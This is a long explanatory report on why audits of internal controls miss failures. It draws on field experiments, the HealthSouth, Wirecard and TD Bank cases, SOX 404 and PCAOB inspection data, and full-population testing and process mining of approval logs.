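- **Payment:** auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, set high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
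- **Re-checks:** independent engineers visited a random subset of the factories and repeated the measurements.
- **Accuracy pay:** in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the re-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. The factories then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from using better auditors.

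The experiment shows that the package worked but not which part was responsible, because every factory in the second group received all of the changes. Auditors may have become more honest because they no longer needed the factory's business, because the fee now paid for real measurements, or because they feared the re-checks. The accuracy pay started a year later, but comparing the two years would mix its effect with that of anything auditors and factories had learned in the meantime. Testing assignment, payment and re-checks in every combination would have required eight groups of about 59 factories each, making the effects much harder to detect.

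The parts probably also depend on one another. If factories still chose their auditors, an auditor caught by a re-check might be even more attractive to other factories with something to hide, unless the regulator also penalized the auditor. If a central fund paid a fixed fee and nobody checked the work, the auditor could save money by inventing the readings. A regulator who adopts only the cheapest part therefore can't count on a proportional share of the benefit.

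Recent evidence from China suggests that monitors can be won over even when they are assigned independently. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* studies private firms that run air-monitoring stations for cities. The assignments are unrelated to the cities' economies or environments, and the firms do not work in their home cities. But a city can still award its assigned firm other contracts. Air pollution drops noticeably around the time the two sign such a contract, which the paper treats as a sign that the city has won over its monitor. For an auditor assigned to the software company, the equivalent would be a consulting contract with that company.

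When misreporting is common, a few re-checks are enough to detect it. If 59% of factories exceed the limit and auditors report that only 7% do, at least 52% of the reports are false. Repeating the measurements at four randomly chosen factories would then expose at least one false report about 95% of the time. But pollution varies from day to day, so a re-check may disagree with an honest report, and judging one auditor fairly takes more readings.

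Approval records are easier to re-check than smoke because the ticket stays the same. A second auditor can examine the same 25 changes and should reach the same conclusions. But if the second auditor also relies on sign-offs, they will miss the same changes that were approved without being read.

### From roads and factories to approval records

None of these field studies tested an internal control of the kind that financial auditors or SOC 2 auditors examine. They measured stolen money, air pollution and deaths. The software company's auditor wants to know how often engineers skip a required approval, and the eight-percentage-point fall in missing road money can't be used to estimate how much that rate would fall if audits were more frequent. A village official who overstates the gravel gains cash, while an engineer who skips a review saves an hour. The engineer may therefore be easier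 to deter, but probably also faces a milder penalty.

Of the four field results, the monitoring-calendar result probably applies best to audits of controls. The polluters in Zou's study had to cut real emissions to look good on monitored days, and enough of them did so that satellite measurements showed the difference. Reviewing every change during an expected audit month is much easier. A manager can also fill in missing approvals after the year ends, whereas an official can't cheaply replace the missing rock in a finished road.

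The Gujarat result is harder to apply to financial audits and SOC 2 reports. Companies usually pay the firms that produce these, so the same conflict of interest exists. But large audit firms have valuable reputations, can be sued, and in many countries have their work inspected by a regulator, so they may not misreport as often as Gujarat's pollution auditors did. The experiment is a reason to expect independent payment and re-checks to make reports more accurate, but it can't be used to estimate the size of the improvement.

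All four field studies depended on a measurement that the audited side did not control: holes in the road, satellite images, death records and repeated readings. A server log that engineers can't edit could provide such a measurement for skipped approvals, and a company could then run its own version of Zou's comparison between audited and unaudited months. This comparison would need far more items than an ordinary audit. If engineers skip 5% of approvals in audited months and 10% in the others, the auditor needs about 430 changes from each group for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. That is too many for someone opening tickets by hand, but easy for a program that matches every log entry to an approval.

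## Case reports: HealthSouth, Wirecard and TD Bank

Three large corporate failures show how a control can fail while someone is checking it. At HealthSouth, an American healthcare company, staff kept false entries below the size at which auditors asked questions. At Wirecard, a German payments company, the auditor relied on evidence from the company and its trustee. At TD Bank, a monitoring programme left out most of the bank's transactions.

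These cases are well known because they ended badly, so they can't show how often such weaknesses matter. Suppose auditors ignore items below a fixed amount at 900 of 1,000 companies, and this has no effect on fraud. About nine in ten of the companies that later collapse in a scandal will still have had such an auditor. To learn whether the threshold made a difference, a researcher would also have to look at the companies that didn't collapse. Much of the detail about these cases comes from people with something at stake, such as prosecutors, defendants and auditors facing lawsuits.

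### HealthSouth: false assets in small pieces

HealthSouth ran about 1,800 clinics, hospitals and other facilities. In March 2003 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company and its founder, Richard Scrushy. The SEC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* (2003) alleges that HealthSouth had overstated its earnings by at least $1.4 billion since 1999 to match Wall Street analysts' forecasts. For 2001 it reported pre-tax income of $434 million, when the true figure was $9 million.

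According to the SEC, senior accounting staff met each quarter to close the gap between actual and expected earnings. Mostly they reduced an allowance for the difference between what HealthSouth billed and what insurers would pay, which raised reported revenue. The allowance was an estimate, so auditors had few documents to check it against. To balance the books, staff also added fictitious assets, labelled "AP Summary", to the records of individual facilities. A second *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief*, which the SEC brought against five accounting officers, puts the false property and equipment at about $1 billion by mid-2002, roughly a third of the total HealthSouth reported.

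On paper, an entry like this had to involve several people before it reached the accounts. James Lamphron, who led the audits for Ernst & Young (now EY) from 2000, called HealthSouth's internal controls "formidable" in a statement for the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The Financial Collapse of HealthSouth Part 2* (2004). His team had looked for sign-offs, documents and the involvement of different departments. He added that a fraud involving the entire senior management could bypass all of these.

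A sign-off could even make an improper entry look better. Michael Vines, a former employee in the fixed-assets department, testified at an earlier hearing that his supervisor had asked him to move ordinary expenses into asset accounts (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *The Financial Collapse of HealthSouth Part 1*, 2004). He said he did it because he was afraid of losing his job, but he was uneasy and asked her to sign the entries. An auditor who checked those entries for a supervisor's signature would have found one.

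The SEC alleged that staff kept the false additions to each facility's fixed assets below the amount at which they knew the auditors would ask questions. They also varied the amounts between facilities, because identical increases would have looked suspicious. In some quarters they spread close to $80 million across many accounts. Divided equally among 1,800 facilities, that is about $44,000 each.

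### The $5,000 figure

Retellings of the case often put the threshold at $5,000. EBSCO's reference article *HealthSouth scandal* states that most of the fictitious assets were valued below that amount because auditors rarely checked such small items. Neither SEC complaint gives a figure.

At the October 2003 hearing, Representative Greg Walden described an allegation that Ernst & Young did not look at anything under $5,000, and Vines confirmed it. Vines said his supervisor had told him to pick out expenses between $500 and just under $5,000 and move them into asset accounts, which let the company spread the cost over several years. But he had never dealt with the auditors directly, so he knew their threshold only second-hand. The expenses he described were also real, though recorded in the wrong account, whereas the "AP Summary" entries stood for assets that didn't exist.

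Staying under the $5,000 limit probably did not hide the whole fraud. To hide $80 million in entries of less than $5,000, staff would have needed more than 16,000 entries in a single quarter, or about nine per facility. They could have produced that many with software, but the SEC described one fictitious line item at each facility, and those items would have had to grow by an average of about $44,000 that quarter. Perhaps the auditors used a low threshold for single entries and a higher one for a facility's total.

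Lamphron told the committee that William Owens, a senior executive who had pleaded guilty, had since indicated through his lawyer that the conspirators did not commit the fraud the way Vines described. This is weak evidence because Owens had admitted to fraud and Lamphron was defending his own firm's work. Still, the $5,000 figure comes largely from one former employee, while the SEC's more general claim about a threshold appears in both of its complaints.

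### What other tests might have found

Monetary unit sampling would have reached the false assets no matter how small the entries staff split them into. If a third of the dollars recorded as property were false, an auditor who picked ten of them at random would have had a 98% chance of selecting at least one false item.

An auditor who selected a fictitious entry would still have had to recognise it. According to the SEC, the auditors questioned one fictitious addition during the audit of the 2000 accounts, and accounting staff altered an invoice for a real purchase of about the same amount at another facility and gave it to them. Vines described the same method, though he thought it was for the 2001 audit. His supervisor searched the payment system for a similar amount, scanned the invoice and edited it on a computer. In one instance, an asset that was supposed to be in Kansas had paperwork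 from Massachusetts.

If an auditor recognises only one such forgery in 20, the 98% chance of exposing the fraud with ten picks falls to about 15%. Visiting the facility to look for the asset would have been far more effective. The SEC alleged that when auditors asked for a facility's list of fixed assets, staff printed a new version that replaced "AP Summary" with the name of a specific asset. This made the list more convincing, but it also made the fraud easier to expose during a visit, because an auditor could look for the named asset and find it missing.

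Ernst & Young already sent people to HealthSouth's facilities for what the company called "Pristine Audits". They used a 50-point checklist that Teresa Sanders, HealthSouth's head of internal audit until 1999, had drawn up on Scrushy's instructions. It covered items such as tidiness and the volume of the music, and Sanders told the committee that it had nothing to do with the facilities' books. Lamphron said that separate teams did this work. If those teams had also looked for a few of the assets listed in each facility's records, they could have supplied the physical evidence that the financial audit lacked.

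HealthSouth's internal auditors could not have filled the gap. By the time Sanders left, about ten of them covered 1,800 facilities and planned around 100 audits a year, so an average facility could expect one every 18 years. More such audits would have helped only a little, because the auditors checked the figures that facilities sent to head office, and accounting staff added the false ones at head office. Sanders had no access to the corporate books, and a chief financial officer also cut off her computer access to the facilities' ledgers.

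For cash, by contrast, the auditors used good evidence, but only for a small part of the population. HealthSouth had overstated its cash by more than $300 million, according to the SEC. Ernst & Young sent confirmation requests for about 50 of the company's more than 2,600 cash accounts, choosing those with the largest balances and the most activity. Lamphron considered this well within industry standards.

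A company can't easily fake a bank's direct reply to its auditors, but staff who know that auditors pick the largest and busiest accounts can put false balances in the others. If 5% of the accounts held false balances, 50 accounts picked at random would have had about a 92% chance of including at least one, while the auditors' selection of the largest and busiest accounts could have included none. The auditors could have confirmed the largest accounts and drawn a random sample from the rest.

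### A search that worked and a tip that didn't

Diana Henze, who ran the process that combined HealthSouth's figures each quarter, found the suspicious entries without sampling, more than three years before the fraud became public. In 1998 she noticed that earnings jumped after colleagues had her reopen the books for late entries. In autumn 1999 she complained to the compliance department and explained which database queries would bring up the entries.

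Kelly Cullison, the compliance director, ran the queries and found large amounts where Henze had said they would be. But she had no access to the supporting documents and could only pass the complaint to her superior, who later told her it was unsubstantiated. The search had worked, but neither Henze nor Cullison had the authority to make the accounting department prove that the entries were genuine.

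The outside auditors, Ernst & Young, had that authority. In mid-2002 Vines, who had left the company, emailed them the names of three accounts from which HealthSouth had moved expenses into assets. Lamphron told HealthSouth's management about the email, which he said auditing standards required, and met them several days later to hear what their own inquiry had found. The auditors then asked the company for lists of the transfers out of those accounts in two months of 2001, and tested items from the lists.

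For two of the three accounts, some of the lists contained no transfers from the business unit that Vines mainly handled. For the third, according to the committee's staff, the auditors examined none of that unit's transfers below $5,000. Wayne Dunn, the audit's senior manager, could not confirm this but pointed out that the email had not included any amounts.

Vines later gave the committee ledger pages that appeared to show bills from a carpet shop and a petrol station among the company's "capital internet costs". Lamphron agreed that anyone who saw those pages would have known something was wrong, but said the auditors had never received them. They had seen only the internet-cost side of the entries. Testing more items from the company's lists would not have solved this, because the lists did not show what the money had paid for.

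A conversation with Vines might have uncovered what the review missed. Lamphron telephoned him three times, but only after the auditors had finished their review, to tell him the result. He defended this by saying that the email was specific enough to act on. He also argued that the auditors should have found some sign of the practice, because their review covered every division and Vines had testified that colleagues in the other divisions were doing the same thing. That argument is weakened by the fact that the auditors did not draw up the lists themselves.

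### Guilty pleas and an acquittal

By October 2003, 15 former HealthSouth officers had pleaded guilty, including all five of its past chief financial officers. According to the Department of Justice, five accounting officers admitted conspiring to falsify the accounts so that reported earnings would meet Wall Street's expectations. Prosecutors charged Scrushy with leading the scheme, but a jury acquitted him, as *Auditors and Banks* notes.

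It is less certain whether better auditing would have caught the fraud earlier. *HealthSouth Report Finds $2.7B in Fraudulent Accounting Entries* (Aguilar, 2004) describes a 14-month investigation for HealthSouth's board. The investigators found more than $2.7 billion in false or unsupported entries over nearly seven years, and said the fraud was hidden through considerable effort and sometimes luck. They reached no conclusion on whether anyone should have discovered it sooner. Their task did not include judging Ernst & Young's work, and they did not have the firm's working papers.

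Lamphron was convinced that another question or document request would only have produced another lie. He was probably right about requests that HealthSouth's accounting staff would have answered, but they could not so easily have controlled a bank's reply, the contents of a clinic or what a former colleague said by phone.

### Wirecard: evidence from the company and its trustee

Wirecard's auditor had to establish whether a few very large bank balances existed. Wirecard, a card payment processor, said that trustees held much of its cash in accounts in Asia. An auditor ordinarily tests such a balance by writing to the bank and having the bank reply directly. EY audited Wirecard from 2009. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that for three years EY had not asked a bank in Singapore to confirm up to €1 billion, and had relied instead on documents and screenshots from a trustee and Wirecard.

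By the time EY audited the 2019 accounts, the money was supposedly in the Philippines. Two banks there said that Wirecard was not a customer and that documents bearing their names were false. According to tv3.lt's *Vokietijos reguliuotoja nubaudė EY dėl vaidmens „Wirecard“ skandale*, EY reported a €1.9 billion shortfall in June 2020, and Wirecard had to admit that the money was missing and soon declared insolvency.

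Wirecard's balances were far too big to fall below any threshold, and sampling more documents would not have helped, because the people who supplied them could also have invented them. HealthSouth's auditors had the opposite problem with cash. They wrote to banks but covered only about 2% of the accounts.

The obvious remedy was for the auditor to write to the bank at an independently found address and have the bank reply directly. This can still fail if someone bribes a bank employee or intercepts the reply. At the Italian food company Parmalat, which collapsed in 2003, auditors had accepted a forged Bank of America letter confirming almost €4 billion in an account that didn't exist. For a sum that large, an auditor could also ask the company to transfer part of the money to an account at a bank the auditor knows. A company with a false balance could do this only by finding real money elsewhere.

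Germany's audit regulator, the Auditor Oversight Body (2023), found breaches of professional duty in the audits of Wirecard and its bank for 2016 to 2018. It fined the audit firm €500,000 and five auditors between €23,000 and €300,000 each. It also barred the firm for two years from taking on new audits of "public-interest entities", which include listed companies. Seven other auditors gave up their licences, which ended the proceedings against them. The ban ran until March 2026, according to wallstreetONLINE's *EY wächst in Deutschland trotz Wirecard-Sanktionen leicht*.

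The regulator did not publish which duties the auditors had breached. Its decision supports the view that the audits were deficient, but the specific point about bank confirmations comes from press reporting. Stern's *Harte Sanktionen gegen Wirtschaftsprüfer EY wegen Wirecard-Skandal* reports that EY said it regretted that the "collusive fraud" had not come to light earlier. The firm said it had learned important lessons and had taken extensive measures since 2020 to improve its audits and risk management.

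More detail may come out in court. In December 2025, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that auditors must open their files to the company they audited, according to the law firm SZA's *Federal Court of Justice rules on auditors' duty to inform* (2026). The ruling gives Wirecard's insolvency administrator access to EY's working papers. Heise's *Wirecard scandal* reports that the administrator is seeking €1.5 billion in damages from EY.

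In a separate ruling, the court kept shareholders' claims against EY out of a collective case about false market information. Shareholders can still sue EY separately for breach of its duties as auditor, according to *Wirecard-Skandal*, a 2026 report by the news agency dpa-AFX. The criminal trial of Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, was then close to a verdict. The parties no longer disputed that a fraud worth billions had taken place, but they still disagreed about who had committed it. Braun denies all the charges and says he was himself a victim of the fraudsters, according to wallstreetONLINE's *Urteil in Sicht*.

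### TD Bank: transactions outside the monitoring system

US banks must watch for signs of money laundering and report suspicious transactions to the government. TD Bank, the American arm of Canada's Toronto-Dominion, had a programme for this, with an automated system that flagged transactions for staff to investigate. In October 2024 the bank pleaded guilty to conspiracy and violations of US anti-money-laundering law. It agreed to pay about $1.8 billion to settle the criminal case, and about $3 billion in total, including settlements with other agencies.

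The US Justice Department said that TD Bank had deliberately left several kinds of transaction out of its automated monitoring system. These included most cheques and all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, the network that carries payroll and many other routine payments. From January 2018 to April 2024, about 92% of the bank's transaction volume, roughly $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored.

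The system's alerts were an incomplete list, like the software company's tickets. A payment that the system never examined couldn't produce an alert, so an auditor who sampled only alerts would have missed the gap. If 92% of payments lay outside the system, two payments picked at random from the bank's payment records would have had a better than 99% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor could have identified it by asking which monitoring rule applied to each payment. An auditor could also have found the gap without sampling, by comparing a list of the bank's payment types with a list of the types that the system covered.

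The exclusions explain only part of what went wrong. The Justice Department said that three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD Bank accounts between 2019 and 2023. One network deposited large amounts of cash at branches and gave employees gift cards, and some staff recognised that the activity was suspicious. Wider automated monitoring would not have made those employees act on what they saw.

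The bank also knew that its monitoring was weak. According to the Justice Department, internal auditors and federal regulators had repeatedly raised concerns about the programme, but the bank held down spending and left the programme effectively unchanged from 2014 to 2022. The case is therefore a poor example of an audit failing to detect a problem. A better sample would mostly have confirmed what management had already heard, although it is harder to delay acting on a figure such as 92% than on a general concern about coverage. In such a case, the next audit should first check whether management has fixed the problems that earlier audits found.

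## How often audits miss weak controls across many companies

To estimate how often audits miss weak controls, researchers need companies whose controls turned out to be weak. They can find such companies through restatements, the corrected accounts a listed company must issue when it discovers a serious error in accounts it has already published. The company often explains that a weak control let the error through. Researchers can then check the original accounts to see whether management or the auditor reported the weakness at the time.

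In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires these reports. Section 404 requires the management of listed companies to assess internal control every year, and the auditors of larger companies to give their own opinion on it. The reports must disclose any material weakness.

### Weaknesses disclosed too late

Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that restated their accounts and whose controls were weak when they made the original error. Only 32.4% had reported a material weakness at the time. The rest had told investors that their controls were effective. The share reporting a weakness also fell during the study period, so Rice and Weber suggest that a general decline in reported weaknesses may not mean that controls had improved.

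A later study by Rice, Weber and Wu had similar results. According to the American Accounting Association, it covered 659 companies that filed restatements between November 2004 and 2010. Of these, 134 (20%) had reported material weaknesses beforehand and 525 had not. Only 314 of the 525 acknowledged weak controls when they restated. The other 211 may have had sound controls and made an honest mistake, or may have had weak controls and never admitted it. If they are excluded, the share that reported weaknesses beforehand rises to 30% (134 of 448). The two studies share authors and probably many companies, so this figure is not an independent check on the earlier one.

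Restating companies may also differ from other companies with weak controls, as Rice and Weber acknowledge. Suppose 1,000 companies have weak controls and half of them report it. If reporting leads to extra checks, perhaps 5% of the companies that reported will later restate, compared with 10% of the others. A researcher who looks only at restating companies finds 25 that reported and 50 that didn't, and concludes that a third of companies with weak controls report them, when half do. The bias could also run the other way. Auditors often notice a weak control because they have found an error, so weaknesses that have not yet caused one may go unreported even more often.

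Incentives seem to affect whether companies report weak controls. For example, a new manager has less reason to defend last year's clean report. Rice and Weber found that companies were less likely to report an existing weakness if they were large, needed outside capital, or paid their auditor a lot for non-audit work. Companies were more likely to report one if they were in poor financial health, had previous reporting or control problems, or had recently changed auditors or managers.

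Companies also reported more weaknesses when their auditors put in more effort. Auditors may find more problems when they test more, but they also work longer after finding one, so this correlation doesn't show that larger samples would have revealed more weaknesses.

Clients of the largest audit firms reported fewer of their weaknesses. Rice and Weber are cautious about this result because auditors influence which companies restate. *Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls* found the same pattern when it compared 56 companies that amended their 2004 control reports to admit material weaknesses with 344 that had admitted them straight away. The companies that amended their reports tended to be larger, to use a Big Four audit firm, and to spend a greater share of their auditor's fees on non-audit work. The 56 include only companies that corrected their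 reports, so 56 out of 400 doesn't measure how often weak controls were missed.

### What US inspectors find

PCAOB inspectors read the files of completed audits, whether or not an error has surfaced, and assess whether the auditor had enough evidence for the opinion. If not, the audit goes into Part I.A of the inspection report, and the share of inspected audits listed there is the usual measure of a firm's performance. The figures below come from the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) and Jha's *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (2026).

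| Audit firms | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 46% | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four, US | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Six largest US firms, including the Big Four | 34% | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms with over 100 listed clients | 53% | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms with 100 or fewer | 65% | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign members of the global networks | 35% | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 81% | 76% | 58% |

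The 2025 results are based on parts of 780 audits by 143 firms. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) estimates the odds at one in 14,000 that random variation produced the Big Four's improvement.

The audits may have improved, or the inspections may have become more lenient. EY, whose rate went from 37% to 28% to 5%, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, according to Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* notes that the SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, has cut the regulator's budget and replaced all but one of its board members, and that audit firms can challenge findings before publication. The essay leans towards leniency as the explanation but concedes that the case is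 speculative. Small US firms, which have much less political influence, improved too, so favours to the Big Four can't fully explain the change. Jha reports that the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, said the regulator was still trying to identify the causes.

These rates combine opinions on the accounts with opinions on internal control, and about 41% of the audits inspected in 2024 did not include a control opinion. The PCAOB's 2013 practice alert reported on controls separately, using inspections of eight large firms in 2010. In 46 of 309 audits, or 15%, the auditor did not have enough evidence for the opinion on internal control. Another 16% had less serious faults in the same work. In 39 of the 46 audits, the auditor also lacked enough evidence for the opinion on the accounts, as can be expected when auditors test fewer transactions because they trust the controls.

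The faults have changed little since then. In 2024 the PCAOB still described auditors who tested a control partway through the year and then did nothing to update the result, even by making inquiries. Others relied on company reports without testing the controls over the data in them. At some smaller companies, auditors had not tested any control meant to stop one person from preparing and posting accounting entries without approval. The PCAOB also decided that year whether firms had fixed the quality problems identified in 101 earlier inspection reports. In about a third of these cases at least one problem remained, and control testing was among the most common remaining problems.

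### Inspection rates and failure rates

The 23% rate is the share of inspected audits that were deficient, not the share of all audits. At the firms it inspects every year, the PCAOB picked roughly three-quarters of audits by risk between 2022 and 2024, and between 16% and 21% at random. For 2024, its staff expected 37% of the audits picked by risk to end up in Part I.A, compared with 19% of the randomly picked ones. For 2023, the two figures were almost the same, at 40% and 39%, so no fixed correction can convert the published rate into a rate for all audits.

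The random group is also small. The PCAOB inspected 312 audits at the six largest firms in 2024. If a fifth of them were chosen at random, the group contained about 60 audits. An estimate of 19% from 60 audits has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

Inspectors can also miss faults, because they read only parts of each audit and concentrate on complicated areas. The PCAOB (2024) warned in a report on KPMG's Canadian firm that its findings are not an assessment of all the work, even on the audits it reviewed. Choosing audits by risk biases the published rate upward, but reading only parts of them has the opposite effect.

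A deficient audit does not mean that the accounts were wrong. If the software company's auditor checked only sign-offs, the audit would be deficient even if a colleague had carefully read every change. Inspectors usually can't tell from the files whether the accounts contained an undetected error. To find out, the audit firm has to go back and do the missing work. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* states that only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led to a restatement. Since 39 audits at the six largest firms were in Part I.A that year, that is reassuring about the accounts. But the centre represents the audit industry, and the firms that do the follow-up work would rather not find a mistake in their own opinions. A low number of restatements is also weak evidence that controls work, because a company can skip a control for years without a material error.

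### Testing the signature instead of the review

The recurring audit fault most closely related to controls that exist only on paper involves management reviews, in which a manager compares recorded figures with rough expectations, such as the budget or last year's figures, and investigates large differences. Auditors often test these reviews because a single one can cover many accounts. An auditor who only confirms that the manager signed the review learns almost nothing about whether it works.

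Under the PCAOB alert, auditors should examine how the manager found and investigated the differences, what the manager concluded, and whether anyone corrected the errors. In one example, the controllers of a company's four branches compare monthly expenses with the forecast, investigate every difference above a limit set by the chief financial officer, and discuss the results with that officer. The auditor repeats some of the comparisons, reads summaries of the discussions or attends them, and checks what the company did afterwards.

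Suppose a controller signs every month but never investigates anything, and the difference exceeded the limit in six months of the year. An auditor who checks only the signatures will find all 12 in order. If the auditor instead picks two months at random, repeats the comparison and asks to see the investigation, there is a 77% chance that at least one of those months required an investigation that was never done.

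A review can also be too coarse to catch much, even when the manager carries it out faithfully. If the limit in the PCAOB's example were $100,000, staff could add $90,000 of false expenses at each branch every month, or $4.3 million a year in total, and no controller would have to investigate. HealthSouth's staff exploited their auditors' threshold in a similar way. A manager who reviews only the company's total would also miss a $150,000 overstatement of one branch's expenses if another branch's were understated by the same amount. The PCAOB therefore wants auditors to judge the limit, the level of detail and the yardstick before testing whether the manager did the work.

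Reviews of estimates are harder to test because there may be no simple comparison to repeat. In 2024 the PCAOB gave examples of auditors who had not evaluated how managers checked the assumptions behind the value of securities, or the revenue and cost forecasts used to decide whether a company's assets had lost value. To tell whether a manager challenged a forecast thoroughly or just approved it, the auditor needs the manager's questions and the answers. If the manager kept no record of these, even a genuine review may leave too little evidence.

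### Small samples or weak evidence

Inspection findings suggest that auditors go wrong more often in the kind of evidence they gather than in the number of items they test. The 2013 alert's list of frequent faults does not include sample size. For 2022 to 2024, the PCAOB sorted faults in control audits into seven categories, including one for the testing of reviews but none specifically for sample size. The closest category covers how much evidence a control's risk calls for, which includes the type and timing of tests as well as their number. No category appeared in more than 29% of the inspectors' written comments on control audits in any of the three years, so samples that were too small probably account for less than that.

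Inspectors check whether auditors followed the standards, which often allow small samples. If an auditor tests 25 changes and happens to miss every skipped approval, the inspector will see a sample of acceptable size with no deviations and have nothing to criticise, so the miss won't appear in the inspection data.

As a rough check, suppose each auditor tested 25 uses of one weak control. For sampling alone to explain why 67.6% of the companies in Rice and Weber's study gave no warning, the control would have to fail only about 1.6% of the time. Most controls weak enough to let through a material error probably fail more often, although a single override of a very large entry can be enough. Sampling is a more plausible explanation for controls that operate monthly. If a manager skipped two months of the year and the auditor tested two, the auditor would have a 32% chance of catching a skipped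 month, about the same as the share of companies that gave a warning.

Some weaknesses may have gone unreported because the company or its auditor found them but judged them too minor to disclose. Rice and Weber analyzed detection and disclosure separately, but they worked from published reports, which do not show how many occasions the auditor tested or what evidence the auditor accepted for each. Determining how many misses came from small samples and how many from weak evidence would require the confidential audit files of the companies that restated.

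## Testing every transaction instead of a sample

An auditor who receives a company's records in electronic form can use a program to apply the same test to every recorded item, instead of to a sample of 25 or 59. This is called full-population testing. To test the software company's approval rule, the program needs three sets of records: the server's log of changes that went live, the log of approvals, and a staff list showing who owns each account.

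### Matching releases to approvals

The program takes each change in the server log and looks up its approval. It flags the change if there is no approval, if the author and the approver are the same person, or if the approval came after the release. Five invented entries show how this works:

| Change | Author's account | Went live | Approval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | ana | March 3, 14:00 | ben, March 3, 11:20 | passes |
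| 102 | ana | March 3, 16:30 | none | no approval |
| 103 | ben | March 4, 09:10 | ops-7, March 4, 09:05 | self-approval |
| 104 | chen | March 5, 18:00 | ana, December 9, 10:15 | late approval |
| 105 | ana | March 6, 17:00 | chen, March 6, 16:58 | passes |

Change 103 looks fine until the staff list shows that Ben also owns the account "ops-7". The program can also use this list to flag approvals by people who lacked authority or had already left the company. The lookup has to start from the server log, because a program that started from the approvals would miss change 102.

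If engineers skip approval on 50 of 10,000 changes, a sample of 59 will probably miss them all, while a program that checks every change will list all 50. It would also find a single unapproved change. The full list shows whether the lapses come from one team or one fortnight, and engineers gain nothing from knowing which month the auditor usually tests. These advantages depend on the logs being complete and the program's rules being correct.

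In a 2026 article for ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, Ashwathama Rajendran argues that samples of 25 no longer work for a system that changes several times a day. The statistics only partly support this. A random sample of 25 measures the deviation rate as precisely for 100,000 changes as for 10,000. But at a 5% rate, the larger population contains 5,000 unapproved changes instead of 500, so a rate that was once tolerable may now be too high.

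### Reconstructing the path of each transaction

Process mining uses time-stamped records to reconstruct the path each transaction took. *Process Mining* (2011) describes each event in a log as a record of one activity, such as an approval, that belongs to one case, such as a purchase. The events of a case, in order, form one run of the process. Software can draw all the paths that occurred, including unplanned ones, or compare each path with the prescribed one.

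The comparison, called conformance checking, shows where each path breaks the rules and can also score how well the whole log follows them, as *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) explains. The list of violations is more useful to an auditor than the score, because a log with one forged approval can still score close to 100%.

Process mining can find lapses that the simple match misses. Suppose Ben approves Ana's change at 11:20, Ana adds 40 lines at 13:30, and the change goes live at 14:00. The match finds an approval by a different person before the release, so the change passes. The full path (write, approve, edit, release) shows that nobody reviewed the last 40 lines.

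Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi give a similar example in *Internal Auditing and Process Mining*. An invoice shows an amount of $120, a date of February 10 and John's signature. The log shows that Mike entered it on February 12 for $100, and that John raised the amount at 8:43 and signed at 8:44. The system recorded these times automatically, so they are better evidence than the invoice date, which staff typed in.

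Process mining can also test whether the same person carried out two steps that the rules require different people to do. Access rights often prevent this by giving the steps to different roles. But Fluxicon's *How To Check Segregation of Duties with Disco* (2014) points out that someone who changes jobs can complete the first step in the old role and the second in the new one.

An auditor who tests every transaction still has to choose the unit to test. In the purchasing data that Jans and colleagues used, staff approved whole orders but paid for individual lines, so the researchers followed each line. The software company has the same problem if one approval covers a release of 30 changes. An auditor who tests each release as a whole may not notice that an engineer added the thirtieth change after the approval.

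### What process mining found at a bank

In *A Field Study on the Use of Process Mining of Event Logs*, Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi (2014) applied process mining to purchasing records from a leading global bank. The bank's internal auditors had already examined the same data with conventional procedures. The researchers found numerous transactions that they considered relevant to an audit and that the auditors had missed, including payments without approval, violations of segregation of duties, and breaches of the bank's own procedures.

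The study is good evidence that a conventional audit can miss control failures that are visible in the records. It doesn't show whether the internal auditors tested too few purchases or checked amounts and signatures without comparing who did what and when. The researchers also decided for themselves which transactions mattered.

*Process mining of event logs in internal auditing* (Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi, 2012), an earlier conference paper by the same team, reported much the same result for a major European financial company. The two papers may use the same company's data, so one may not independently confirm the other.

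In the paper with the invoice example, Jans and colleagues followed 10,000 order lines at one such company and found that eight paths accounted for 91% of them. Every payment came after an invoice with the same reference number, and when an order had to be both signed and released, a different person did each step. But in 21 cases, the person who released the order had also recorded that the goods arrived. The company's system was not set up to prevent this.

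A random sample of 59 order lines would have had about a 12% chance of including one of the 21. However, an auditor could have found the missing block without any sample, by trying once to do both steps from the same account. Checking the full log also revealed that staff had done this, and how often.

Handler and Preslmayr (2023), in *Case Study*, describe an audit of purchasing for the City of Vienna, where they work. The auditors tested all 2,550 cases and then sampled the irregular ones. About 7% of cases began with an invoice and staff entered the order only later, according to results published on the blog of Fluxicon, a process mining vendor. This suggests that employees had bought things without prior authorisation. In addition, 17% of invoiced orders had no release, but these were exempt from the requirement. Only one release broke the rule that a second person must be involved.

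Full records also help auditors find the cause of a lapse. *As Transparent as Possible, System Implementation Governance Using Process Mining* (2024) examined a newly introduced system in which staff often performed steps in the wrong order. The violations rose and then fell, and 192 of them were associated with particular business units and projects. In *Process Mining of event logs*, Chiu and Jans (2019) also tested the full log at a large European bank and searched for employees involved in several potential violations. Chiu's doctoral thesis describes the same analysis.

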